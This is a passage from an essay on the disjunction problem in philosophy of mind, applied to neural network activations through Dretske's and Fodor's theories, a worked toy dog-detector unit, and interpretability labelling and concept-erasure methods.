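# Misrepresentation and the disjunction problem for neural network activations

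## Why a state that means whatever causes it cannot be wrong

The disjunction problem is about what determines the meaning of an internal state in a brain or a computer program. Suppose an artificial neural network sorts photographs by combining the outputs of many small elements, called units. One unit "fires" (puts out a high number) at photographs of dogs, and occasionally at a fox photographed at dusk. Most people would say that the unit means "dog" and that firing at the fox is an error. Someone else could say that it means "dog or fox at dusk", which would make the firing correct. The record of firings fits both descriptions equally well. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor named the problem in 1984, when he was writing about human thought, and philosophers and AI researchers have since raised it for neural networks.

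A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input; the word also covers the list of numbers that a whole layer outputs. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a meaning, which here is the unit. Its content is what it represents, and so sets the standard by which a firing is right or wrong. A state misrepresents something when it presents it as having a property it lacks. The unit's firing at the fox at dusk is false on the error reading, where its content is the narrow "dog", but true on the disjunctive reading, where its content is a broader "this or that".

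### Signals that cannot be false

Smoke means fire, in the sense that if there is smoke, there must have been a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning and gives another example, in which Colleen's spots mean that she has measles. If she doesn't have measles, the spots never meant that she did. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well, and is then false. Thoughts can be false in the same way, since people can think that Colleen has measles when she doesn't.

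Causal theories of content try to explain thoughts using only the sort of relation that connects spots to measles. Fodor called the simplest version the crude causal theory. Robert Cummins's chapter *Covariance II* summarizes it as the view that a mental symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. The immediate problem is that some things that are not cats cause the cat symbol, and some cats do not.

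Fred Dretske, then at the University of Wisconsin, gave the relation an exact form in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In the summary that Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, published two years later, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. Dretske had reasons for demanding certainty. With a bar of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both. Information would also leak away along a chain of good copies, since two links at 0.91 can leave less than 0.9 between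 the ends. And any bar below 1 would be arbitrary.

A signal therefore cannot carry false information, because if the probability of F given the signal is 1, then s is F. Dretske accepted this and compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Because the unit sometimes fires at foxes, the probability of a dog given a firing is below 1, so the firing does not carry the information "dog" even when a dog is in the picture. It carries the information that the picture shows one of the things that make the unit fire, which is true every time it fires.

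### Lowering the bar to "highly probable"

An obvious repair is to drop the requirement of certainty, as the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed in *Probability and information*, his commentary on Dretske. Most later theories of this family have dropped it. Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that any theory that accepts a probability below 1 leaves room for some error. If 0.9 is enough, a unit can mean "dog" even though one in ten of its firings happens when no dog is present.

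The trouble is that "dog" is never the only description to clear the bar. For any two properties A and B,

P(A or B | firing) = P(A | firing) + P(B | firing) − P(A and B | firing).

P(A and B | firing) cannot be larger than P(B | firing), so P(A or B | firing) is never lower than P(A | firing). For example, if a unit fires 100 times, at 90 dogs, 8 foxes at dusk and 2 other things, "dog" is correct for 90% of the firings and "dog or fox at dusk" is correct for 98%.

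| Candidate content | Firings that fit | P(content given firing) | Firings that count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 90 | 0.90 | 10 |
| dog or fox at dusk | 98 | 0.98 | 2 |
| whatever fires it | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.90 accepts all three candidate meanings, and raising it to 0.95 excludes only "dog". No threshold accepts "dog" alone, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate selects the meaning under which the unit never errs.

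Asking how reliably dogs fire the unit works better than asking how reliably a firing indicates a dog. Suppose the 100 firings came from 1,000 photographs, of which 100 showed dogs and 40 showed foxes at dusk. The unit fired at 90% of the dogs and 20% of the foxes, so it fired at 70% of the two groups combined (98 of 140), and "dog" scores higher than "dog or fox at dusk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* make this point about one theory of this kind. Weissglass (2020) proposes to solve the disjunction problem with a related measure, on which the content of a signal is the event whose surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) the signal reduces most. "Dog" also scores higher on that measure, because a firing multiplies the probability of "dog" by 9 (from 0.10 to 0.90) and that of "dog or fox at dusk" by only 7.

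But "dog" also competes with the set of pixel patterns that fire the unit. Every one of them fires it, and a firing multiplies the probability of such a pattern by 10, from 0.10 to 1.00. So unless something besides the probabilities rules out pixel patterns, the unit now means a pattern of pixels, not a dog. "Dog facing the camera in daylight" may well outscore "dog" too. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober took 8 theories that fix content by probabilities alone, along with 240 hybrids of them, and asked whether each could select "dog" over both "dog or fox" and the state of the retina. Some theories could rule out the first alternative and some the second, but none could rule out both.

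Artiga and Sebastián also object that such theories make content depend on how common things are. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and a predator's bee-detecting state may fire at more droneflies than bees because droneflies are more common. It would be strange if killing some bees could change what the predator's state means. The same problem arises with a test set. If we add 5,000 more photographs of foxes at dusk to the set above, and the unit fires at a fifth of them, P(dog | firing) drops from 0.90 to about 0.08, even though the network hasn't changed.

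### Fodor's formulation

The arithmetic is a modern version of an argument in Fodor's (1984) *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Suppose that situations of type S usually cause a state R, and that situations of another type T sometimes cause it too. A causal theorist would like to say that R means S and that the occurrences caused by T, which Fodor calls "wild", are false. But R correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. If correlation determines information, and information determines representation, then R means "S or T", and the wild occurrences are true after all. Fodor saw this as a "principle of charity" built into causal theories: "what it is taken to represent is what it correlates with best".

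He also gave a shorter argument that doesn't rely on correlations. If S causes R, then S is the case. If S is also R's truth condition, then R is true. So a theory that takes a state's truth condition to be one of its actual causes can only assign truth conditions that are already met.

Dretske tried to solve the problem by separating learning from use. A child learns "bird" from birds, under a teacher who makes sure that the examples are good ones. If the child later points at an aeroplane and says "bird", the internal structure that formed in response to birds is now responding to something else, and it misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird. Fodor thought this move ingenious but hopeless. He objected that nobody can say when learning stops, and that an aeroplane that sets off the response after training would presumably have set it off during training too, had one flown past. The correlation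 that training established was therefore with "bird or aeroplane". The same objection applies to networks, since the absence of foxes at dusk from a training set does not show that training produced a unit for dogs only. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child about the aeroplane. Fodor replied that content would then depend on the teacher's intentions, which are the kind of thing the theory was supposed to explain.

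### Four kinds of unwanted cause

A theory has to exclude other things besides foxes at dusk from the content of "dog". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the unwanted causes into four kinds, and each has a counterpart in a neural network.

- **Look-alikes.** Foxes at a distance, wolves, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs may all cause the thought of a dog. For the unit these are the foxes at dusk, along with any toy or costume that produces a similar picture.
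- **Direct stimulation.** LSD, a brain tumour or a well-placed electrode might produce the thought with no animal present. Researchers do this to networks on purpose, by writing a value straight into an activation. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses such stimulation to find labels: it intervenes on the part of a model that processes images and has a language model describe the result.
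- **Associated prompts.** The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs. In a language model, the same question might well activate whatever the word "dog" activates. Here nobody has mistaken anything for a dog, so a theory can face the disjunction problem even where there is no error to explain.
- **Intermediate stages.** Between the dog and the thought lie the reflected light and the image on the retina, and these cause the thought as surely as the dog does. Between the dog and the unit lie the pixel pattern and the activations of every earlier layer.

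Counting only what causes the state under normal conditions removes many look-alikes from the list, because dusk is poor light, and most direct stimulation, because electrodes are not normal. It leaves the Fido question, which is an ordinary question, and the pixel pattern, which is present even in the best light. Fodor pressed two further objections. If only dogs in good light fix the content, the restriction doesn't explain why the content is "dog" and not "dog in good light". And if the state does mean "dog" in good light, the restriction doesn't explain why it means the same at dusk.

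Fodor's example of the coin in his pocket shows that appealing to "normal" conditions does not by itself determine what a state represents. The coin's diameter varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays fixed, and with his body temperature if the air temperature stays fixed. There is no fact about which of these the coin measures and which is background. There is such a fact about a thermometer, because people made it to measure something. Many philosophers have therefore tried to explain a state's content by its function, meaning what selection or learning shaped it to do. Fodor later proposed asymmetric dependence, on which a state means dog rather than fox if foxes cause it only because dogs do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal has won general agreement.

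### Why not accept that the unit is never wrong?

A researcher could let a unit mean "whatever fires it", but then saying what the unit means would add little to saying what fires it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a conception of representation, common in machine learning, on which any state that carries information about a thing represents it. On that conception a person's heart rate represents their excitement, yet nobody would say that a heart is mistaken about excitement when it speeds up on the stairs. Baker and colleagues argue that the conception lacks a principle for identifying misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the scene reaches to the wrong side, even though their visual states carry as much information as before. They also argue that it fails to give states a definite content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds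 to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture, and on the information view it plausibly represents all three.

Philosophers tie representation to the possibility of error because a belief can explain why somebody reached left when the cup was on the right only if the belief can be false. Roche and Sober allow that some beliefs may never be false, but hold that a theory goes too far if it implies that no belief can be. Some interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have adopted the requirement. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as a representation of a property only if the pattern correlates with the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. David Chalmers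 seems right to say, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the third condition is a test a theory of content has to pass, but does little to determine what the content is. The condition therefore does not settle whether the unit was wrong about the fox.

### Labels made from activations

Researchers usually label the parts of a language model by looking at what activates them. Many of these labels are for features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activations into many simpler components. In the method *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes, a researcher collects the texts that activate a feature most strongly and prompts another language model to summarise what they have in common. Researchers have now done this for millions of features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also uses activation to test a proposed label. A language model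 reads the label and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. A feature that responds strongly to dogs and more weakly to foxes at dusk could pass under both "dog" and "dog or fox at dusk".

These procedures cannot classify a feature as having one meaning but sometimes firing falsely. Under the grading instructions in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), for example, a feature gets a 0 if it is specific and every example fits the label, a 1 if it is broad or noisy but every example still fits, and a 2 if some examples do not fit, in which case it "appears polysemantic", meaning that it has several meanings. The fox at dusk can only widen the label or split it into several. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that makes the disjunction explicit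 by sorting inputs from the top 1% of activations into five clusters and producing one description for each.

A label that covers everything that makes a feature fire is the better label for predicting when it will fire. But it is a poor guide to what the model took a picture to show, because it includes the model's mistakes in the feature's meaning. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, a speaker called John imagines a network with a vector for horses that sometimes fires at cows in the dark. A method based on correlation would assign the vector a mixed meaning, even though it means "horse" and the network is wrong about some cows. A reader's comment adds that the error may not be the model's. If a cat feature fires at raccoons, the fault may lie in the autoencoder, and the model's own cat detector may have worked correctly.

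Comparing several models does not avoid the difficulty. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, is the claim that models' internal representations converge as the models grow, because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence comes from kernel alignment, a measure that compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model's activations with how similar the same pair is in another's. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that such evidence cannot settle what the activations represent. Two models that both place foxes at dusk close to dogs will score as well aligned, and the score would be the same whether both were mistaken about foxes or both correctly represented a category that includes them.

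Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of accidental correlations grows with model size. Much of the reported convergence disappeared after their correction for this. The result is evidence about how much alignment there is, but the argument about content would hold even if the alignment were perfect.

### Only predictions can be wrong

Another reader of the dialogue between John and Steve thinks the puzzle rests on a confusion, because concepts are labels and only predictions can be right or wrong. When a horse detector fires at a cow in the dark, this reader would ask what the system predicts someone would see if they pointed a flashlight at the animal. If the system gives even odds to brown fur and to black and white spots, then "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of what the detector means. If it confidently predicts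 a horse and the light shows a cow, it was wrong in an objective and physical sense.

This is a good test, and better than the labelling methods above, because it covers what a firing leads to as well as what causes it. A system that predicts a horse and then encounters a cow has made an error, whatever we call its detector. But the prediction is also a state of the system, so it needs a content too. Suppose a video network has a late-layer activation that arises in the dark, and we would like to call it the expectation of a horse. When the light comes on, a horse follows this activation 95% of the time and a cow follows it 5% of the time. If the activation means whatever tends to follow it, then "a horse or a cow will appear" is right every time, while "a horse will appear" is right only 95% of the time, so the cow confirms the prediction. To count the cow as a surprise, we must already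 have decided that the activation predicted a horse.

The regress stops at the network's output, which can be checked against the real data. If the network outputs a brightness for every pixel of the next frame, its training procedure can subtract the output from the real frame, and any difference is an error. A language model's probabilities for the next word can be compared with the actual word in a similar way. But these comparisons only identify errors about pixels and words. Steve remarks in the dialogue that a language model which writes that the earth is flat may, by its own standard, be predicting the next word well. The training procedure supplies no target value for the unit in the middle of the network, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the unit's firing at the cow was false.

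## A toy dog detector that fires at foxes: Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem starts from the fact that foxes at dusk fire the dog unit because they look like dogs, whereas dogs don't have to look like foxes to fire it. If dogs stopped firing the unit, foxes presumably would too. But if foxes stopped because the network had learned to tell them apart from dogs, dogs could still fire it. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. He proposed it in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* and revised it in *A Theory of Content* in 1990.

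The proposal depends on what would happen if things were different, not on how common foxes are, what a teacher intended or which conditions are normal. That is hard to find out about a brain, but anyone with a copy of a network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another) can change one and run the same photographs again. This makes a network look like a good place to try the proposal.

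### What the theory requires

The theory is about laws such as "dogs cause R", where R is a state like the firing of the unit. These laws can have exceptions. Hilary Putnam, in the chapter *A Theory of Reference*, compares them to a geologist's rule that rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another, other things being equal. In the summary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, R means dog if three conditions hold:

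1. It is a law that dogs cause R.
2. If anything else actually causes R, it does so only because dogs do, while dogs would cause R even if it didn't.
3. The dependence in condition 2 holds at a single time, not through history.

The 1990 version adds that dogs must actually have caused R at some point (Uslu, 2024, *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*). The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa found a further condition implicit in the theory, that something other than dogs must also cause R. Fodor calls this robustness. For example, a thought about cows is about cows whether a cow, a glass of milk or another thought caused it.

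The third condition addresses cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivation doesn't mean food. Someone might learn to recognise dogs entirely by looking at foxes, and we wouldn't want their dog thoughts to mean fox. In *Covariance II*, Cummins imagines a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice have become so rare that she has never seen one, so she practises on shrews. She would never have learned to respond to shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she wouldn't respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews, so her history doesn't make either response the basic one. Fodor answers that only her present dispositions count, which Cummins found rather ad hoc.

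Fodor offered the conditions as sufficient for meaning, not as necessary, so if a state fails them, the theory does not determine whether it has a meaning or what that meaning is. Failing them does not imply that the state means nothing, or that it means "dog or fox".

### How to stop dogs from firing a unit

To apply condition 2, we have to suppose that dogs no longer cause R and then ask what else would change. Putnam doubted that such suppositions have a definite sense. He writes that if somebody asked him what would happen if cats didn't make people say "cat", he would reply, "What situation do you have in mind?"

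For a network, we can at least list the situations. A researcher could edit the weights leading into the unit, or raise its threshold, the level its total input must exceed before it fires. The researcher could also leave the network alone and change how dogs look, for instance by editing the ears and snouts out of every photograph.

Retraining the network from scratch without dogs would test something different. The new network might never develop the unit, which would show how the response to foxes arose, not what sustains it now. Condition 3 excludes this kind of dependence on history, as in the example of the bell and the food. It is less clear whether it also excludes fine-tuning (further training of a finished network). If only the final weights matter, fine-tuning is just a slow way of editing them.

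### A unit with four inputs

In this constructed example, a unit has three inputs for visual cues (a snout, a coat and a tail position), each with a weight of 1. It fires if its total input is above 1.5. Dogs show all three cues, which gives a sum of 3. Foxes show the first two, which gives a sum of 2. A fourth input, with a weight of 2, responds to a pattern unrelated to animals, such as a certain kind of static. The static also gives a sum of 2, so dogs, foxes and static all fire the unit.

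The table shows what happens under five changes. A sum that only equals the threshold doesn't fire the unit.

| Change | Threshold | Dogs | Foxes | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 3, fires | 2, fires | 2, fires |
| raise threshold to 3 | 3 | 3, silent | 2, silent | 2, silent |
| raise threshold to 2 | 2 | 3, fires | 2, silent | 2, silent |
| lower third weight to −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, silent | 2, fires | 2, fires |
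| smallest joint change that silences dogs | 1.875 | 1.875, silent | 1.25, silent | 2, fires |
| smallest joint change that silences foxes | 1.667 | 2.667, fires | 1.667, silent | 2, fires |

Changing the unit's threshold shows the asymmetric dependence Fodor requires. Any threshold high enough to stop the unit firing at dogs also stops it firing at foxes and static, whereas a threshold of 2 stops it firing only at foxes and static. The laws linking foxes and static to firing therefore depend on the law linking dogs to firing, and not the reverse, so on Fodor's account the unit means "dog" and its firing at foxes is an error.

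But this test only ranks causes by how strongly they drive the unit. If the static had a weight of 4, it would rank first and the unit would mean "static". Researchers who label a feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly rely on the same ranking, so asymmetric dependence would add only a theory of why their method works.

Lowering the third weight to −0.5 gives the opposite result. Dogs now reach only 1.5 and no longer fire the unit, while foxes, which never used the third input, still do. The fox law therefore doesn't depend on the dog law. Mark Greenberg argues in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* that this is the usual situation. In general, he holds, part of the mechanism by which dogs cause R plays no role in how other things cause R, so removing that part would end the dog law but not the others.

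This argument only partly works for the toy unit. Deleting the third weight doesn't stop the unit from firing at dogs, because their other two cues still add up to 2. To stop it from firing at dogs but not at foxes, we have to make the third cue count against firing, and Fodor could object that this builds a new mechanism instead of breaking an old one, as he asked. His objection wouldn't apply to a deeper network in which an earlier layer has separate units for dog snouts and fox snouts, and for dog coats and fox coats. Deleting the two dog units would stop the firing at dogs and leave the firing at foxes unchanged, without adding a new mechanism.

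Changing how dogs look has the same effect. If dogs lost their first two cues, their sum would be 1 and they would stop firing the unit, but foxes would still fire it. Cummins makes this point about mice and shrews. Shrews make him think "mouse" because they look mousey. If mousey looks stopped producing the thought, neither animal would produce it, so the dependence would run both ways. If instead one of the animals lost its mousey look, the other would still produce the thought, so there would be no dependence in either direction. To get Fodor's asymmetry, we must break the mouse law by the first method and the shrew law by the second. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against doing so, but thinks that a theory this tricky no longer explains why the thought means "mouse".

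His argument assumes that shrews look exactly as mousey as mice. The toy unit fits Fodor's account better because foxes show fewer cues than dogs. Raising the threshold slightly stops the unit firing at foxes but not at dogs, and raising it further stops it firing at both, so the same method produces the asymmetry. His remaining point is that other methods give different answers.

### The smallest change

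Fodor could reply that we shouldn't be free to choose. When people ask what would have happened if a match had been damp, they imagine a world as much like ours as possible except that the match is damp. Likewise, when we ask what would happen if dogs didn't fire the unit, we should imagine the smallest change that stops dogs from firing it.

For the toy unit, we can calculate the smallest change that stops it firing at dogs. Suppose we measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights and the threshold. Dogs exceed the threshold by 1.5. The three cue weights and the threshold contribute equally to that margin, so the smallest change that removes it moves each by a quarter of 1.5, or 0.375. The weights fall to 0.625 and the threshold rises to 1.875. Foxes then reach only 1.25, so the unit stops firing at them too.

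In the other direction, foxes exceed the threshold by 0.5, and this margin depends on the first two weights and the threshold. Moving each of the three by 0.167 removes the margin, leaving the two weights at 0.833 and the threshold at 1.667. Dogs still reach 2.667, so the detector keeps firing at them. The same rule, applied in both directions, therefore shows that the detector's response to foxes depends on its response to dogs, but not the reverse.

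The static, however, enters through an input that the dog calculation doesn't use, and its sum of 2 is still above 1.875. Condition 2 covers everything else that causes R, so the unit fails it, and we can't conclude that the unit means "dog". Uslu describes a similar difficulty that the philosophers Aytekin and Sayan raised. Horses cause cow thoughts by looking like cows. Milk also causes cow thoughts but doesn't look like a cow, and Aytekin and Sayan argue that causes of this kind need a separate explanation. If cows stopped prompting the thought because people no longer recognised them, it isn't obvious why milk should stop prompting it too.

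The rule also needs a measure of size, and the answer depends on which one we choose. Suppose we add up the amounts by which the numbers change, without squaring them. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3 is then a change of 1.5, and so is lowering the third weight from 1 to −0.5. The joint change has the same size, since it consists of four moves of 0.375. The three are tied, and no smaller change to these numbers silences dogs. One of them silences everything, one silences only dogs, and one silences dogs and foxes but not static. Fodor's theory gives no way to break the tie.

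Putnam found the same problem with ordinary words. Fodor's theory requires that cats would still prompt people to say "cat" even if pictures of cats didn't. But the closest world in which pictures of cats don't prompt the word may be one where most people don't know what cats look like, so cats wouldn't prompt it either. Putnam allows that Fodor could save the asymmetry by requiring only that cats sometimes prompt the word, since a few zoologists would still recognise one. That repair relies on differences between speakers, so it isn't available for the unit, which either fires at the photographs or doesn't.

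### An exaggerated dog

Even if we choose the first measure and disconnect the static, the smallest-change rule gives the wrong content. A dog whose third cue is twice as strong as usual, such as a caricature with an enormous tail, has a sum of 4, which is 2.5 above the original threshold.

To silence it with the smallest overall change, we should change the third weight twice as much as the other weights and the threshold, because the third weight now counts double. If the first two weights each fall by *d*, the third falls by 2*d* and the threshold rises by *d*, the margin shrinks by 7*d* (one *d* from each of the first two weights, four from the third and one from the threshold). The margin is 2.5, so it reaches zero when *d* = 0.357. The weights are then 0.643, 0.643 and 0.286, and the threshold is 1.857.

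Ordinary dogs now reach only 1.571, so they no longer fire the unit, and neither do foxes. The same change leaves the exaggerated dog with a sum of 2.5, above the threshold of 1.875, so it still fires the unit. The unit's response to ordinary dogs therefore depends on its response to exaggerated dogs, and not the reverse. The unit would mean "exaggerated dog", and every ordinary dog that fired it would be an error.

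Exaggerating all three cues makes the problem worse. By the same calculation, the law for a dog with every cue doubled is more fundamental than the law for the dog with the large tail, and the law for a dog with every cue tripled is more fundamental still. If cues can be as strong as we like, there is no most fundamental law. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so in a real image network the series would presumably end, but at whatever extreme picture the input format allows. The threshold test has the same defect, since it also favours the largest sum.

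Fodor's 1990 version partly solves this problem. It requires that things of the relevant kind have actually caused R, so if no exaggerated dog has ever fired the unit, the unit can't mean "exaggerated dog". But a single cartoon in the data would bring the problem back, and it would be very odd if one cartoon could change what the unit had meant all along.

The requirement creates a problem for thoughts about unicorns, because no unicorn has ever caused a thought. Uslu reports an argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who imagines "shunicorns", which look just like unicorns but are really small zebras with a horn on the forehead. If a state can mean only what has actually caused it, then no simple state can mean "unicorn". If merely possible causes count too, the state could just as well mean "shunicorn", since a world with unicorns is no closer to ours than a world with shunicorns.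 Exaggerated dogs would then count as well, whether or not anyone has drawn one.

### Writing the activation in by hand

Condition 2 requires that every other cause of R depend on dogs causing R. Adams and Aizawa objected that direct stimulation of the brain, by an electrode or a drug for instance, can also cause R, and that this doesn't seem to depend on dogs causing it. The condition would then rarely or never hold. Uslu considers the reply that these other causes do depend on dogs. He finds no concrete evidence for it, though he thinks the theory may yet overcome the objection.

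The objection is stronger for networks. A researcher can make the activation high by writing in a high value, whatever the weights or threshold are, because the new value replaces the one the unit computed. So the law linking this intervention to high activation doesn't depend on the dog law under any of the changes in the table, including the threshold change that supported Fodor's account.

Condition 2 applies only to things that actually cause R. Most people never have electrodes in their brains, so the objection might not apply to human thoughts. But interpretability researchers set activations by hand every day, and it would be absurd if a unit lost its meaning the first time somebody did so.

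A better response is to count only causes that act through the network's inputs. The boundary between inputs and later processing is clearer in a network than in a brain, where it's hard to say whether a drug acts on the senses or on the processing that follows. I think a defender of Fodor should accept this restriction.

 It doesn't deal with the static, however, which arrives through an input like everything else.

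### Pixel patterns

A dog fires the unit only through a picture of it. Suppose all dogs produce the same picture. If that picture no longer fired the unit, dogs wouldn't fire it either. But if dogs changed their appearance, the old picture would still fire the unit. So the law connecting dogs to the unit's firing depends on the law connecting the picture to its firing, and not the reverse. By Fodor's conditions, the unit therefore means a pattern of pixels. In the toy unit, it would mean "snout, coat and tail cues together", whether or not an animal was there.

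Fodor can reply that real dogs produce many pictures, so no single picture is fundamental. If we removed one, dogs would still fire the unit through the others. Robustness rules out a second candidate for the content, the whole set of pictures that fire the unit. Fodor held that a link in a causal chain is not the content of a state if the state never occurs without it. Every firing that comes through the inputs comes from a picture in the set, so the unit has no causes outside the set.

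Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute both of Fodor's reasons for ruling out sensory stimulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that having many pictures also counts against "dog" as the unit's content. Dogs would still fire the unit if we removed one picture, and each picture would still fire it if we broke the link between dogs and all their pictures. So the picture laws don't depend on the dog law, and there may be no fundamental law.

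The appeal to robustness also seems to exclude too much. A unit that fires only at dogs has no other causes, so it isn't robust, and the theory can't assign it the meaning "dog". A unit would have to make some mistakes before Fodor's conditions could give it a content.

### Two kinds that look the same

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. Suppose both caused the same state in someone at that time. If jadeite had stopped causing it, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. This dependence is symmetric, so the state can mean neither "jadeite" nor "nephrite". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it can't mean "jade" either, because breaking the law linking either mineral to the state would also break the law linking jade to it.

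One of Fodor's two replies to cases like this relies on the person's intentions. People who use a word such as "water" intend it for one kind of stuff, so if they learned to tell real water from a perfect imitation, they would stop applying the word to the imitation. Their use of the word for the imitation therefore depends on their use of it for water. But an intention already has content, which is what the theory has to explain, and it is implausible that a single unit has intentions.

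Fodor's other reply was to accept some disjunctions. Baker described a person who has met only robot cats that look just like real ones, and who then sees a real cat. Fodor agreed that her word "cat" is true of both, but denied that she has the concept "cat or robot", since she has never had the separate concept of a robot cat. In his view, her mistake was to think that everything she called a cat had something in common besides being one or the other. This reply is sensible for a few odd cases, but it concedes the disjunctive reading in each of them.

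If a dog and a perfect model of a dog produce the same pixels, no change to the network can separate them, and Fodor could accept that the unit is true of both. Foxes at dusk are harder to classify. Fodor thought that a frog's fly-catching state means "little black dot" and not "fly", because no frog could learn the difference. But Macbeth was wrong about his dagger, because people can at least sometimes distinguish daggers from apparitions.

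A network with frozen weights that always confuses dogs and foxes seems to be in the frog's position. With further training, it might learn to tell them apart, which would put it in Macbeth's position. Whether the unit was wrong about the fox would then depend on whether we describe the network as trainable or as frozen, and both descriptions fit the same file of weights.

### Does the dependence come from the meaning?

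The most serious charge is that Fodor has the explanation backwards. On his theory, foxes can set off a certain chemical event in the brain only because dogs can. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that it is tempting to explain this dependence by saying that the event means "dog" and people associate foxes with dogs. But that explanation is circular, because Fodor meant the dependence to explain why the event means "dog". Putnam finds the same circle in the supposition that cats don't cause people to say "cat". The easiest way to make sense of that supposition is to imagine that the word refers to something else, and Fodor can't use reference to explain what reference is.

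Fodor had answered a similar worry in 1987. Protons cause thoughts about protons only through a good deal of inference, which involves states that already have contents. He replied that the theory needs only the reliable connection between protons and the thought, however it comes about. The same answer would apply to dependence. Cummins compares this reply to defining caloric, the fluid people once thought heat was, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition avoids circularity but doesn't explain what caloric is.

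Fodor can use the toy unit to answer the simplest form of the charge. Under the threshold test, the unit's firing at foxes depends on its firing at dogs because the cues that foxes show are a subset of the cues that dogs show. This dependence follows from how the unit sums its inputs, and it would hold even if nobody had ever thought of the unit as meaning anything. In this respect a network is a better case for Fodor than a brain, where the mechanism is mostly unknown.

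But the charge returns when we ask why we should break the dog law by raising the threshold rather than by lowering the third weight. If we choose the threshold because it gives the answer "dog", we are using the meaning to choose the dependence. A defender needs another reason. The size of the change would be the natural one, but it leads to ties and exaggerated dogs.

### Could concept erasure or unlearning test the theory?

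Researchers have several tools that could break a law in a real network, but the studies closest to Fodor's theory don't use them to test asymmetric dependence. Landau and Keren raise the disjunction problem for current networks, then go straight to theories of function without testing Fodor's solution. Lovering and Pavlick's *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) does report experiments based on Fodor, but they test the criteria for concepts that he set out in 1998.

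They made pictures of 18 classes by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of edge, with 1,000 training pictures per class, and ran them through five image networks. They then used concept erasure, which removes from a layer's activations the directions that a simple classifier could use to tell one concept from another. If the network represents a class by combining "horizontal", "oval" and "fuzzy", erasing "horizontal" should leave the other two concepts intact. It should also reduce the network to guessing on classes that involve "horizontal", without affecting the other classes. Erasing a concept did leave the others intact, but the networks fell short on the tests of whether the concepts cause the output.

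That shortfall matters when using erasure to test Fodor's theory. If a classifier can no longer find a concept but the network's answers don't change as expected, the erasure may have missed the information the network uses, in which case it hasn't broken the law. Lovering and Pavlick note that their method removes only linear information, that they report results after removing a single direction, and that newer methods would probably give different results.

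A direct test would erase whatever lets dogs fire a unit and check whether foxes still fire it, then do the reverse. The toy unit shows how this test could go wrong. If its three cues are treated as the activations of a layer, a dog is (1, 1, 1) and a fox is (1, 1, 0). Erasing the direction that distinguishes dogs from a blank picture reduces the sum to 0 for both animals, so the unit fires for neither. Erasing the direction that distinguishes foxes from a blank picture also removes the first two cues from dogs. This leaves dogs with a sum of 1, which is below the threshold, so the unit again fires for neither. By this test the dependence is symmetric, as it was with jade.

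Erasing the direction that distinguishes dogs from foxes doesn't help either. It removes the third cue, which leaves every dog with the same cues as a fox, and the unit still fires at both.

Unlearning (further training meant to remove one ability from a finished network) has a different weakness, because it usually also aims to leave everything else unchanged. If a researcher made a network unlearn dogs while rewarding it for keeping its other responses, foxes might well continue to fire the unit, but only because the training had protected that response. The researcher would have to leave the response to foxes unprotected when removing the response to dogs, and vice versa. Repeating the experiment with threshold changes and small edits to the weights would also be worthwhile. If the response to foxes depended on the response to dogs under every method, and the response to dogs never depended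 on the response to foxes, the choice of method would matter much less than it does in the toy unit.

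## A bird classifier that responds to water: what training selected for

In Fodor's theory, what a state means depends only on its present dispositions, not on how it acquired them. Most of his rivals start from that history. They hold that a state means what evolution or learning shaped it to respond to or track, so it is false when it responds to something else instead. Trained networks are good for testing this idea because the people who train them can record every picture, label and correction.

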